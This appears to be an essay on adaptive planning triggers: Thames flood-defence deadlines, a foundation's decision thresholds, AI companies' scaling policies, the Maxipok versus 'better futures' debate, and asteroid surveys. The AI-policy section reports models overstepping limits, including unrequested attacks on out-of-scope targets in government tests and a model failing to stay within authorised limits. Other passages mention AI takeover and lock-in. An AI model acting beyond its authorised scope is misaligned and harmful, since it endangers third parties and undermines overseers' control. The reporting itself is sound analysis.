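A rise of 4.2 metres would have required a barrage, a permanent dam that shuts out the tide and has locks for ships. Planners no longer had to prepare for that much by 2100 once the worst case fell to 2.7 metres. The current plan, in the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, does not include a barrage among its seven options for this century. It mentions one only as something that may be necessary "at a much later date".

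The new worst case was 1.5 metres lower, but it did not change what the planners recommended for the near future. All four routes began with maintaining and raising the existing defences, and they diverged only after the water had risen by more than 50 cm. The research was therefore of little use for the decisions the agency faced at the time, but it was useful for later ones because it showed that the most drastic route was less likely to be needed.

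The worst-case projection could rise again, and Climate London describes it as the most uncertain of the projections. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a study that projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres in the sea around Britain by 2100. The study's reasonable worst case, which includes unstable ice sheets, is a rise of more than 15 metres by 2300, three times the level at which London might have to retreat. A planner who looked only as far as 2100 would miss this possibility.

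### Turning limits into dates

The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including how often the barrier closes. The most important are sea level and the height of the largest surge tides. For each flood defence measure, the planners estimated the water level at which London would need it and how long it would take to build. They then worked backwards to a decision point, the water level at which someone has to order the work. Because nobody knows how fast the water will rise, each decision point has a range of possible dates.

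Flood defences can take decades to plan and build. The Thames Barrier and its associated defences took 30 years after a flood in 1953, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008). Agreeing on a barrier early does not help much if no land is available for it, so the agency intends to secure the right to land for every option until it chooses one.

Reeder and Ranger call this approach "scenario neutral" because planners can make decisions without knowing how likely each climate scenario is. This is true of the limits, since a wall that fails after a rise of 60 cm will fail at that level in any scenario. But the planners still relied on a judgement about probability when they used the most likely rate of rise to choose their preferred route and estimate the dates.

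Measurements alone might also come too late. The sea in the estuary rose by an average of 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). At 3.6 mm a year, it would rise only about 30 cm between 2018 and 2100. Most projections are higher because they include acceleration. If the agency waited until it had measured that acceleration, there might not be 30 years left to build a barrier. It therefore uses the latest projections as well as measurements. After each review it can switch to another route, revise its recommendations or move the deadlines, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

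### What the 2023 review changed

The Environment Agency completed its first full review of the plan in 2023. The table is based on the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose what will replace or improve the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
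| Have the chosen option working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Favoured options | Improve the present barrier, or build a new one at Long Reach | None; all options stay open |

The agency moved the deadline for choosing ten years earlier because it had concluded that it needed more time for planning and approval before construction. The date for having the new system working stayed the same. A trigger can therefore change when planners learn more about how long their own work will take, even if they learn nothing new about the danger.

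The upstream deadline moved for a different reason. The agency can maintain the Thames Barrier properly only if the barrier closes no more than 50 times a year on average. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a computer model that simulates future closures many times, with different assumptions about sea level, tides, storms, river flow and forecast accuracy. In the simulations, closures reached the limit sooner than the agency had expected, partly because tides follow multi-year cycles and closures increase at the peaks. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open during more high tides.

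It matters that the limit is an average, because a rule that responded to a single bad year would have brought the deadline forward for no good reason. The barrier closed 74 times in the 2010s, and 50 of those closures were in 2013–14.

The review also revived the option of storing flood water in fields beside the river, which the original project had rejected after detailed modelling. In 2023 the agency found that the costs and benefits of the options had become more similar, and it is now considering flood storage again, although this would need more reliable forecasts. The agency could not have returned to this option if it had allowed builders to cover all the possible storage areas in the meantime.

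The present dates may still be too late. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relays a Financial Times report in which unnamed officials say the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because frequent use is wearing it out and leaving too little time for repairs. Haigh gives the same range in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, but even lasting that long depends on closing the barrier less often for river floods, improving forecasts and raising London's walls. If the officials are right and a new barrier takes 30 years from decision to completion, the agency should decide between 2020 and 2030, at least ten years before the present deadline. The agency plans to reassess all the options by 2030.

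A signpost such as the number of barrier closures can also improve while the danger gets worse. The agency now sometimes closes the barrier to reduce river flooding in west London. When it stops doing this for smaller floods, there will be fewer closures and the barrier will last longer, but the risk of flooding in parts of west London will rise. The agency plans other protection for those areas.

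### Setting a trigger with numbers

The foundation can use the same reasoning for its laboratories. It will need a larger team of inspectors once there are 60 laboratories, and the team will take five years to recruit and train. If four laboratories open each year, 20 will open in that time, so the foundation should start recruiting when there are 40. If six open each year, it should start when there are 30.

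The foundation's count may also be wrong. Suppose its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 laboratories, so that about two-thirds of counts are within 3 of the true number. If the true number is 30, the count is as likely to be below 30 as above it. To have a 95% chance of noticing in time, the foundation should set the trigger about 5 lower, at 25. In general,

trigger = limit − (time needed × fastest growth worth preparing for) − allowance for error,

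which here is 60 − (5 × 6) − 5, or 25. The foundation has 20 laboratories to inspect today, so although the limit may be ten years away, it may have to act in little more than a year.

This calculation assumes that the foundation counts the laboratories continuously. If it counted them only every five years, as many as 30 could open between counts, and even a trigger of 25 could come too late. More frequent counts may therefore be more useful than more precise ones.

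A low trigger can also make a foundation act too early. If it starts preparing new inspectors when there are 25 laboratories and only four more open each year, the inspectors will be ready when there are 45, almost four years before it needs them. If it waits until there are 40 laboratories and six more open each year, the inspectors will be ready about 20 months late.

To choose between the triggers, the foundation has to compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a miss. Suppose paying idle inspectors would waste 4 units, while leaving laboratories unchecked for 20 months would do harm worth 12. The lower trigger is then better if

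probability of fast growth > cost of false alarm ÷ (cost of false alarm + cost of miss),

which is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. If a miss were ten times as costly, the figure would be about 3%. For catastrophes, planners should therefore usually accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, unless the false alarms are also very harmful or lead people to ignore the next warning.

### Different thresholds for starting and stopping

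The foundation can also use a probability as a trigger. Its protective programme against danger A costs 8 units and would avert a loss of 100, so the programme is worth starting when the probability of the loss is above 8%, if waiting would bring no new information.

Suppose 5 of those 8 units pay for setting up the programme and 3 pay for running it. Once the foundation has spent the first 5 units, it cannot get them back, so it should keep the programme going as long as the probability is above 3%. The good news about A lowered the probability to 5.2%. At that probability, a foundation that already has a programme should keep it, even though a foundation without one should not start one.

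This gap also prevents the plan from changing with every small movement in the estimate. Suppose the true probability stays at 8%, but the foundation's annual estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the foundation started the programme whenever the estimate was above 8% and stopped it whenever the estimate was below 8%, it would reverse its decision every two years on average. If it stopped the programme only when the estimate fell below 3%, random error would almost never make it stop.

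The gap does not prevent false starts, however. If the true probability were 6%, the estimate would have only a 2.3% chance of exceeding 8% in any one year, but about a 37% chance of doing so at least once in 20 years. If that happened, the foundation would begin a programme it did not need and, because of the gap, would probably keep it.

The foundation could reduce the chance of a false start over 20 years to about 1% by getting a second, independent estimate before acting. But it would respond more slowly to real danger. If the probability rose to 9%, two estimates in the same year would both exceed 8% about 71% of the time, compared with 84% for one estimate. The check is worthwhile if the foundation has time to wait, but would be a mistake if the danger could strike within months. As with repeated studies of danger A, the second estimate helps this much only if its errors are independent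 of the first's.

The gap can be too wide. If the foundation set the stopping point at 0.1%, it might never stop anything, which would bring back the inertia that triggers are supposed to prevent. It can reduce this problem by recording why it chose each threshold. A later board could then see that the 3% figure came from the cost of running the programme, and change it if that cost changed.

### AI companies' promises

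Companies that develop AI have much more control over their own triggers than the Environment Agency has over sea level, because they write the thresholds, test their own models and decide what to do about the results. They also lose money and may fall behind competitors if they stop development.

Anthropic sets out its conditions for changing course in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy now relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

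The argument for this exception is that if one company pauses while equally capable competitors carry on, the danger remains and the worried company has less influence. But a pledge with this exception will rarely apply in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to take risks. Anthropic must also judge for itself whether its lead is significant. The news site Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

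A plan can change without its triggers having failed. The Thames planners moved deadlines earlier because new evidence suggested that they had less time. Anthropic instead removed the response that would have been most burdensome to it. A trigger gives outsiders little assurance if the planner can cancel it when it becomes burdensome, even if the planner has good reasons.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, including High and Critical. In early August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. According to Axios's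 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days after the confirmation, it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The threshold therefore had some effect. OpenAI acted while the result was still uncertain, as a planner who allowed for measurement error would, and restricted the most dangerous uses. But reaching the level did not prevent a release. It is also hard to tell how much the threshold itself achieved, because OpenAI was already tightening its controls after its agents attacked another company in July.

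Releasing a model with such restrictions makes sense if the safeguards work. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. This does not show that the released version is unsafe, only how much depends on the safeguards.

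Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The reports do not mention a capability threshold.

Outside evaluators could make these triggers harder to ignore. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing such evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to match it. Evaluators could check whether a model had crossed a threshold, but each company could still change its promised response unless the evaluators or a government could enforce it.

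## Whether to move resources from preventing disaster to improving the future

When danger A receded, the example foundation took 17 units away from it and gave about 7 of them to improving the future. A follower of the philosopher Nick Bostrom might object that all 17 should have gone to preventing the other dangers. Under Bostrom's Maxipok principle, anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe.

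MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Against Maxipok* (2026) that the Maxipok principle depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy. They make their full case in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

### The assumption behind Maxipok

Dichotomy is the claim that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and that nothing people do can lead to a future in between. Suppose every good future were worth between 95% and 100% of the best one. Improving a good future could then add at most 5 percentage points, while preventing a catastrophe would add at least 95. A planner could safely ignore everything except the chance of catastrophe. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously from bad to good.

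To show what Maxipok leaves out, *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. 0 and 1 mark the values without and with the action. A planner who follows Maxipok considers only how the action changes P.

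Suppose there is a 1% chance that terrorists will kill everyone with advanced biological weapons this century. A strong world government would remove that danger, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. The first part of the formula is a gain of 1% of K₀ and the second is a loss of 5%, so the world government would do more harm than good, even though following Maxipok would mean choosing it.

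### Are futures all or nothing?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who rules the world, for example, might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

A defender of Dichotomy can answer that people's selfish wants are limited, so very rich people will eventually spend most of their wealth on moral goals. But those goals may be mistaken. People could, for example, spend their wealth on endless temples to their favourite god. And no amount of wealth can satisfy some selfish wants for everyone, such as the desire to be the richest person alive.

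Another defence is that a near-best future may be easy to reach. A hundred billion free and happy people, living in peace on a restored Earth, might seem about as good as anything could be. On this view goodness has an upper limit, and most civilisations that survive will come close to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that badness does not seem to have a similar limit, because a world of suffering could always be larger. Some bad futures would then be far worse than others, so making one less terrible could be very valuable.

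The last defence is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times as good as almost any other likely use. A civilisation would then either find that use or achieve almost nothing by comparison. Some evidence suggests that experiences differ this much. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people perceive light, sound and weight on a roughly logarithmic scale, so the strongest sensations may be less extreme than their causes would suggest. The paper recommends agnosticism, which seems right because neither finding is much evidence about what minds in the distant future could experience.

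Even if one use of resources is vastly better than any other, different groups may divide the resources among themselves. If one group controls 20% of the stars and uses them perfectly, while the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 20% of the best possible one. Raising that group's share to 21% would improve the future without preventing a catastrophe.

The argument from division works best if there are only a few groups. If many thousands of groups settled space, their successes and failures would tend to average out. Most surviving futures might then be worth about the same, and a planner could do little to change the average. Preventing extinction before space was settled would matter most, much as Maxipok implies.

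MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody knows which of these views is right. A planner who thinks Dichotomy is 50% likely also thinks there is a 50% chance that futures vary continuously, so may gain something by improving them. A defender of Dichotomy could reply that far more is at stake if it is true. But a planner who favours theories because of their stakes will soon have to favour still more extreme ones, which is the difficulty Thorstad raised with his dictator Carol.

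### Does a harmful lock-in already count as a catastrophe?

Defenders of Maxipok can also give up the strict form of Dichotomy and argue that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise be. Such a lock-in would destroy a large fraction of expected value, so it would count as an existential catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. On this view, people who work to prevent a permanent tyranny are following Maxipok.

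This reply covers many of the projects that MacAskill and Assadi recommend, but not the world government, which reduces the future's value by only 5%. Whether it covers a lock-in that halves that value depends on the vague fraction α in Greaves's definition, so that part of the disagreement is about terminology. The substantial question is how often people will have a chance to make small but permanent changes, and nobody has good evidence about that.

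Maxipok may also be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by whether people would do better with another rule. It has a practical advantage in international politics, because rival governments can agree not to destroy the world more easily than they can agree on which values or institutions should last forever. MacAskill and Assadi's alternative, attending to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, gives much less definite guidance.

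### Existential hope

In a 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt and Ord named the idea of improving the future "existential hope". They define it as the chance of an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. J. R. R. Tolkien coined the word "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Escaping from a totalitarian regime that had seemed almost certain to last would be an existential eucatastrophe, and the origin of life was probably another.

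One could call a missed eucatastrophe a catastrophe, since humanity would have failed to reach its potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find this unnatural, because if life never appears on a planet where it might have, it is odd to say that the planet suffers a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

They thought that some people were already pursuing existential hope by steering towards a world well prepared for whatever obstacles come. Such a world would be safer as well as better, so people who work on reducing danger can pursue existential hope too.

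### The S and F model

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates the two aims more sharply. He defines Surviving (S) as the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, and Flourishing (F) as the expected value of the future if people avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future. The example foundation first estimated S at 84.6% and F at 30%.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) derives the model by giving extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of the futures a planner thinks might happen. The expected value of the future is then

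S × F + (1 − S) × value of the future after a catastrophe.

Forethought counts an event as a catastrophe only if it all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The second term is therefore tiny, which leaves

expected value ≈ S × F.

Humanity might still be destroyed in a later century, but Forethought assumes that nothing done today can change that risk. Under that assumption, the risk lowers the value of every option by the same factor, so it does not affect the comparison between S and F.

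MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for S and 10% for F, which give an expected value of 8%. The gap in S is 20 percentage points. Closing 1% of it raises S by 0.2 points, and each of those points is worth a tenth of a point of value, so the gain is 0.02 points. The gap in F is 90 points. Closing 1% of it raises F by 0.9 points, and there is an 80% chance that humanity will be there to benefit, so the gain is 0.72 points. That is 36 times as much. In general,

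gain from closing 1% of the gap in F ÷ gain from closing 1% of the gap in S = S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S).

The table gives both gains, in percentage points of the best feasible future, for several estimates.

| S | F | Gain from closing 1% of the gap in S | Gain from closing 1% of the gap in F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 84.6% (the foundation before the news) | 30% | 0.046 | 0.59 | 13 |
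| 89.2% (the foundation after the news) | 30% | 0.033 | 0.62 | 19 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.005 | 0.855 | 171 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |

If S is the chance that we survive and F is the value of the future if we do, as a share of the best we could achieve, then there is more to gain from improving F whenever S is larger than F. Forethought suggests that there is about 100 times as much to gain, and considers any ratio from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill pointed out that if F is 10%, existential risk only needs to be below 90% for improving F to offer more, though the argument weakens as the risk rises. If S is 80% and F is 10%, raising F to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating existential risk.

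The ratio also depends on where the planner draws the line between a poor future and a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that if humanity survives, the future has a 90% chance of being worth 2% and a 10% chance of being worth 82%. The average is 10%, as in MacAskill's example. But a planner who counts a future worth 2% as an existential catastrophe would put S at only 8% and F at 82%. The ratio then falls from 36 to about one-fiftieth, although only the definition has changed. A planner should therefore not move money between projects merely because the ratio is high. The ratio is useful only if the planner applies one definition throughout and knows which outcomes each project would change.

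### What changes when the danger recedes

If S rises from 80% to 95% and F stays at 10%, the ratio rises almost fivefold, from 36 to 171. Work on F becomes only about a fifth more valuable, because humanity is 95% likely to be there to benefit instead of 80%. The ratio rises mainly because the remaining danger is a quarter of what it was, so removing 1% of it does a quarter as much good.

Good news about survival is therefore only a weak reason for a funder who already works on improving the future (F) to spend more. It is a much stronger reason for a funder who works on preventing disaster (S) to look for something else to work on.

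The size of the shift depends on whether the next grant removes a fixed share of the remaining danger or a fixed number of percentage points. Removing one percentage point of danger is worth 0.1 points of value whether S is 80% or 95%. Raising F by one percentage point is worth 0.8 points when S is 80% and 0.95 points when S is 95%, so the ratio of the second benefit to the first rises only from 8 to 9.5.

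When the foundation learned that A was probably easy, work on A lost almost half its value, because each grant removed the same share of a smaller danger. A grant that cuts danger B by one percentage point is worth at least as much after the news about A as before. The rise in S was therefore a reason to take money out of A, but not out of B.

### Rescued worlds and safe worlds

The model treats S and F as independent, but a world that only just survives may be badly run in other ways. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely kinds of world. In a well-run world, F is 19% and the chance of existential catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, F is 1% and the chance of catastrophe is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the chance of catastrophe is 20%.

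Suppose people learn that a catastrophe would have happened if they had not prevented it. Such a catastrophe was nineteen times as likely in a badly run world, so by Bayes' rule there is a 95% chance that they live in one. The expected value of F falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe was therefore worth only about a fifth of what they would have estimated from the average future.

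If people instead learn that the world was well run all along, S is 98% and F is 19%. The danger is lower in both cases, but the future looks ten times as good in the second.

The table extends Forethought's example by supposing that humanity then faces a second danger with the same odds as the first. The last two columns show the gain in value, in percentage points, from removing the second danger completely and from raising F to 100%.

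| What people have learned | Chance that the world is badly run | Expected F | Risk from the second danger | At stake in the second danger | At stake in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.38 | 70 |
| They narrowly prevented a catastrophe | 95% | 1.9% | 36% | 0.38 | 62 |
| The world was well run all along | 0% | 19% | 2% | 0.38 | 79 |

The expected loss from the second danger is the same in every row because a badly run world has nineteen times the risk of a well-run one and a nineteenth of the quality. Multiplying the average risk by the average F would have given 2 points, more than five times the correct figure, because most of the risk is in the worlds whose futures are worth least.

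Improving F matters more after people learn that the world was safe than after they narrowly save it, because a narrow rescue suggests that the world is badly run and so less likely to survive long enough to benefit. A funder who treated a rescue simply as good news would overestimate the case for moving money to F and overlook the 36% chance that the next danger will end in disaster. After a rescue, the most useful projects may be those that make the world better run, because they would both reduce the risk and raise F.

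A planner should also consider which danger people averted. A large asteroid is as likely to hit a well-run planet as a badly run one, so deflecting an asteroid without much trouble would hardly lower the estimate of F. Narrowly preventing a nuclear war is more worrying because wars are more likely when governments are reckless or hostile.

The effect can go the other way. Forethought considers a case in which much better algorithms let people get far more from each unit of computing power. AI would then advance faster and be more dangerous, but a surviving civilisation could also achieve more with the same resources. Someone who prevented an AI takeover might therefore expect a better future than average. Forethought thinks the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, but acknowledges that this is debatable. The conclusion depends on guesses about how closely a world's danger is related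 to the quality of its future, and the figures in the example are illustrative.

If a danger is low because of continuing protection, most of the money has to stay in protection, and people may learn little from the low danger about how well the world is run.

### How hard is it to improve the future?

A large gap in F does not justify funding work on it if the funder cannot close any of the gap. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his position, and so he claims only that F and S are of similar priority.

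The projects he has in mind include preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, giving advanced AI good values, settling the legal rights of digital beings, and deciding who may use resources in space. Many of these need laws or treaties. A foundation can stockpile masks or pay for research on making AI safe, but it cannot change international law on its own. Some projects may also meet opposition. For example, people who profit from using digital minds may resist granting them welfare rights, even if the minds deserve them.

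Other problems may arise only after AI has transformed the world. Work done on them now could prove irrelevant, and AI systems may later do it better. New fields also take years to produce results, so Forethought thinks this work looks more promising if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

One reason for optimism is that problems are rarely extremely hard to make progress on. If returns were logarithmic and each doubling of spending solved only 1% of a problem, solving a tenth of it would take about a thousand times the original spending. Forethought thinks that problems which seem at all tractable usually differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100. Work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade earlier, when there were hardly any organisations to join or fund. Researchers then found more promising approaches and set up organisations that could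 use the money.

That history is encouraging but selective, because people remember the fields that grew. It also shows that a field can absorb money and talent, which is easier than improving the long-run future.

The neglect of work on F may compensate for some of its difficulty. Forethought estimates that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the United States. Governments spend far less than that now, but they may spend much more as the danger becomes obvious. Few people feel as strongly about how their descendants will use distant stars. The same indifference also makes work on F harder, since it is easier to inform people about a danger they already fear than to interest them in something they do not care about.

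Forethought guesses that work on F is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on S and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. But if neglect multiplies the value of work on F by 10 and low tractability divides it by 100, a ratio of 36 falls to 3.6. If neglect multiplies it by 100 and low tractability divides it by 10, the ratio rises to 360. In the pessimistic first case, Forethought's lowest ratio of 1.9 falls to 0.19, which would make work on S about five times as valuable as work on F.

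The foundation's figure of one-fiftieth lies within Forethought's range for tractability. Some of the 7 units could sensibly go toward finding out whether anyone can make progress on F at all.

### Effects that wash out

Improvements to the future may also fade. Empires and laws that seemed permanent have disappeared, and a better constitution written today might make no difference in a million years. If only extinction has permanent effects, a planner who cares about the very long term should work only on preventing it.

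*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this objection would not justify Maxipok. If tyrannies and bad values always fade, they are not existential catastrophes, and the planner should maximise only the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. That would exclude much work on AI safety, because an AI civilisation that replaced humanity would still be of human origin.

MacAskill and Assadi think that a permanent lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by storing copies of itself and checking them for changes in its goals. If settlers in other star systems could easily defend themselves, the first division of space could last as well. Even a short-lived change might matter if it came just before a lock-in. A dictator who held power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then use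 advanced AI to rule for ever.

An AI system with fixed goals might still drift, because what it learned about the world could change how it understood those goals. Over very long periods, even rare accidents might let people escape its control. These possibilities make permanent lock-in less certain but do not show that it is impossible.

A planner can allow for the doubt by multiplying the value of work on F by the chance that its effects will last. With S at 80% and F at 10%, the ratio of 36 falls to 3.6 if that chance is 10%, and to 1 if it is about 3%. With S at 95%, the ratio of 171 falls to 1 only when the chance is about 0.6%. So a fairly small chance of lock-in is enough to keep work on F worthwhile, unless that work is also much less tractable.

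### If the future may be bad

Forethought assumes that F is positive. If F is negative, the average future is worse than extinction, and raising S does harm. Raising F is good in either case, because it makes a good future better or a bad one less bad. A planner who is unsure whether the future will be good therefore has a reason to favour work on F.

The case for moving resources from preventing disaster to improving the future is weaker than it looks, because a project intended to improve the future may make it worse. For example, legal rights might protect vast numbers of digital minds from mistreatment, but if those minds could vote and greatly outnumbered people, humans might lose control of their future.

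Defending Maxipok by assuming that goodness has an upper limit greatly strengthens the doubt about whether survival is good. If a happy civilisation on one planet is already near the limit, settling all of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems could add almost no further good. But if badness has no limit, filling those systems with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of this would make survival harmful on average. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a reason to doubt that the limit supports Maxipok.

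Survival may also matter less if others would take humanity's place. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop a civilisation if humans alone died out. It estimates a chance of about 50% that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. Both estimates are very speculative, and being replaced would not reduce the harm that extinction would do to people alive today.

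Some people hold that preventing extreme suffering matters more than creating happiness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a surviving future has a 90% chance of being worth +20 and a 10% chance of being worth −80. F is then 10%, as before. Making the good future worth 21 would add 0.9 points, while cutting the chance of the terrible future to 9%, with a 1% chance of a future of zero value in its place, would add 0.8. The two projects look about equally good. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight would value the second project at 8 points and rate the average future at −62.

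Someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness would usually not want money to go to preventing extinction, since a larger civilisation could contain far more suffering. They might still support work on AI safety, because an uncontrolled AI system could cause enormous suffering. MacAskill classifies preventing astronomical suffering as work on improving the future (F), although his essays mostly concern making good futures better. A board whose members disagree about the weight of suffering should therefore not treat "improving the future" as a single programme. Its members may agree more easily on reducing the chance of the worst futures, which they all consider valuable.

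### Work that serves both aims

In March 2025, during *Existential Choices Debate Week*, members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of futures in which humanity survives. One participant in the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* thought the question gave little guidance because much work affects both. They classed nearly all work on existential risk from AI as improving surviving futures, reasoning that the AI systems would survive even if every human died. In MacAskill's model, by contrast, preventing a takeover by valueless AI counts as work on S.

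Disasters that fall short of extinction are equally hard to classify. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill counts preventing them as one way to steer the future, presumably because a society rebuilt after a terrible war might have worse values or institutions. A foundation could therefore keep the same nuclear-risk programme and change only its stated reason for funding it.

A planner can avoid having to classify projects by estimating each one's effect on S and F separately. Suppose a project to improve how governments make decisions about AI would raise S from 80% to 81% and F from 10% to 10.2%. The expected value of the future would rise from 8% to 8.26%, a gain of 0.26 points. If the danger receded, so that S was 95% and the project raised it by only 0.25 points, the gain would still be 0.22 points. The project would lose less than a fifth of its value, while one that affected only S would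 lose three-quarters. A foundation that is unsure how quickly a danger will recede could favour projects like this because they reduce the need to move money later.

### When resources cannot move

Even when the next unit of resources would do more good elsewhere, the foundation may be unable to move it. Money is the easiest resource to transfer, but donors often attach conditions to it. People who gave money to prevent pandemics may not want it spent on the law of outer space, and a public agency may have legal authority to deal with only one hazard. If the danger recedes, donors may stop giving, leaving nothing to transfer.

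Such conditions matter less than they seem to, as long as the foundation also has unrestricted money. After the good news, its best plan was to spend 33 of its 100 units on A. If donors had reserved 20 units for A, the foundation could still have followed the plan by adding 13 unrestricted units. The restriction would have changed the result only if donors had reserved more than 33 units. If they had reserved 45, the other programmes would have shared the remaining 55, and improving the future would have received about 23 units instead of 28.

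Unrestricted money may be especially useful for work on F. Forethought notes that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funded work on AI takeover and pandemics, would not want to fund many areas of this work. A donor who is free to fund those areas therefore has more reason to do so. A foundation whose money is useful mainly because few others will pay for protection against A has more reason to fund that protection instead.

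Skills are harder to move. Forethought thinks that work on F suits people who know something about many subjects, can work without settled methods and take unusual moral questions seriously. A specialist in vaccines may have none of these strengths. Suppose work on F is worth 1.5 times as much as work on A when equally capable people do it. A specialist who would be half as productive after moving from A to F would produce 0.75 times as much value as before, so they should stay. Forethought likewise expects personal fit to decide many career choices, and thinks many people will do more good in the established fields of existential risk.

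If the foundation dismissed its specialists after one favourable study and a later study showed that A was hard, it might also need years to train replacements. It can reduce this risk by shrinking the programme gradually, without replacing people who leave. If a tenth of the staff left every year, spending on A would fall from 50 units to about 33 in four years, and the foundation could use the savings to hire people already suited to the new work.

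## What was done when the apparent danger changed: asteroids, nuclear war and AI

Governments, foundations and researchers have had to revise their plans for asteroids, nuclear war and AI. Asteroid impacts came to look much less dangerous as astronomers searched the sky. The danger of nuclear war fell at the end of the Cold War and later rose again. In AI, some people turned from extinction to other dangers shortly before a series of incidents provided new evidence. To judge these decisions fairly, we have to compare them with what people knew at the time.

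### The search for large asteroids

In 1998 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's). Congress wanted astronomers to find 90% of those at least 1 km wide by 2008. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) modelled how deaths would depend on an object's size. It assumed that an object 1.5 km wide would kill a tenth of the world's population, and that one more than 10 km wide would kill everyone.

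By 2010 astronomers had found nearly 85% of an estimated 940 objects at least 1 km wide, and none of them could hit the Earth within a century. Estimated deaths from impacts fell from more than 1,000 a year before the survey to 91. These are averages over many thousands of years. In almost every year nobody dies, but a very rare impact could kill an enormous number of people. For comparison, the National Research Council put deaths from earthquakes at 36,000 a year and from shark attacks at between three and seven.

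The estimate fell proportionally more than the number of undiscovered large objects did. If all the large objects had been equally dangerous, finding 85% of them would have left about 150 deaths a year from the rest. The Council estimated only about 45, plus a similar number from all smaller objects. This is probably because telescopes find the biggest asteroids first, and those would kill the most people. The Council had also lowered its estimate of deaths from tsunamis, although it warned that this change might not be justified.

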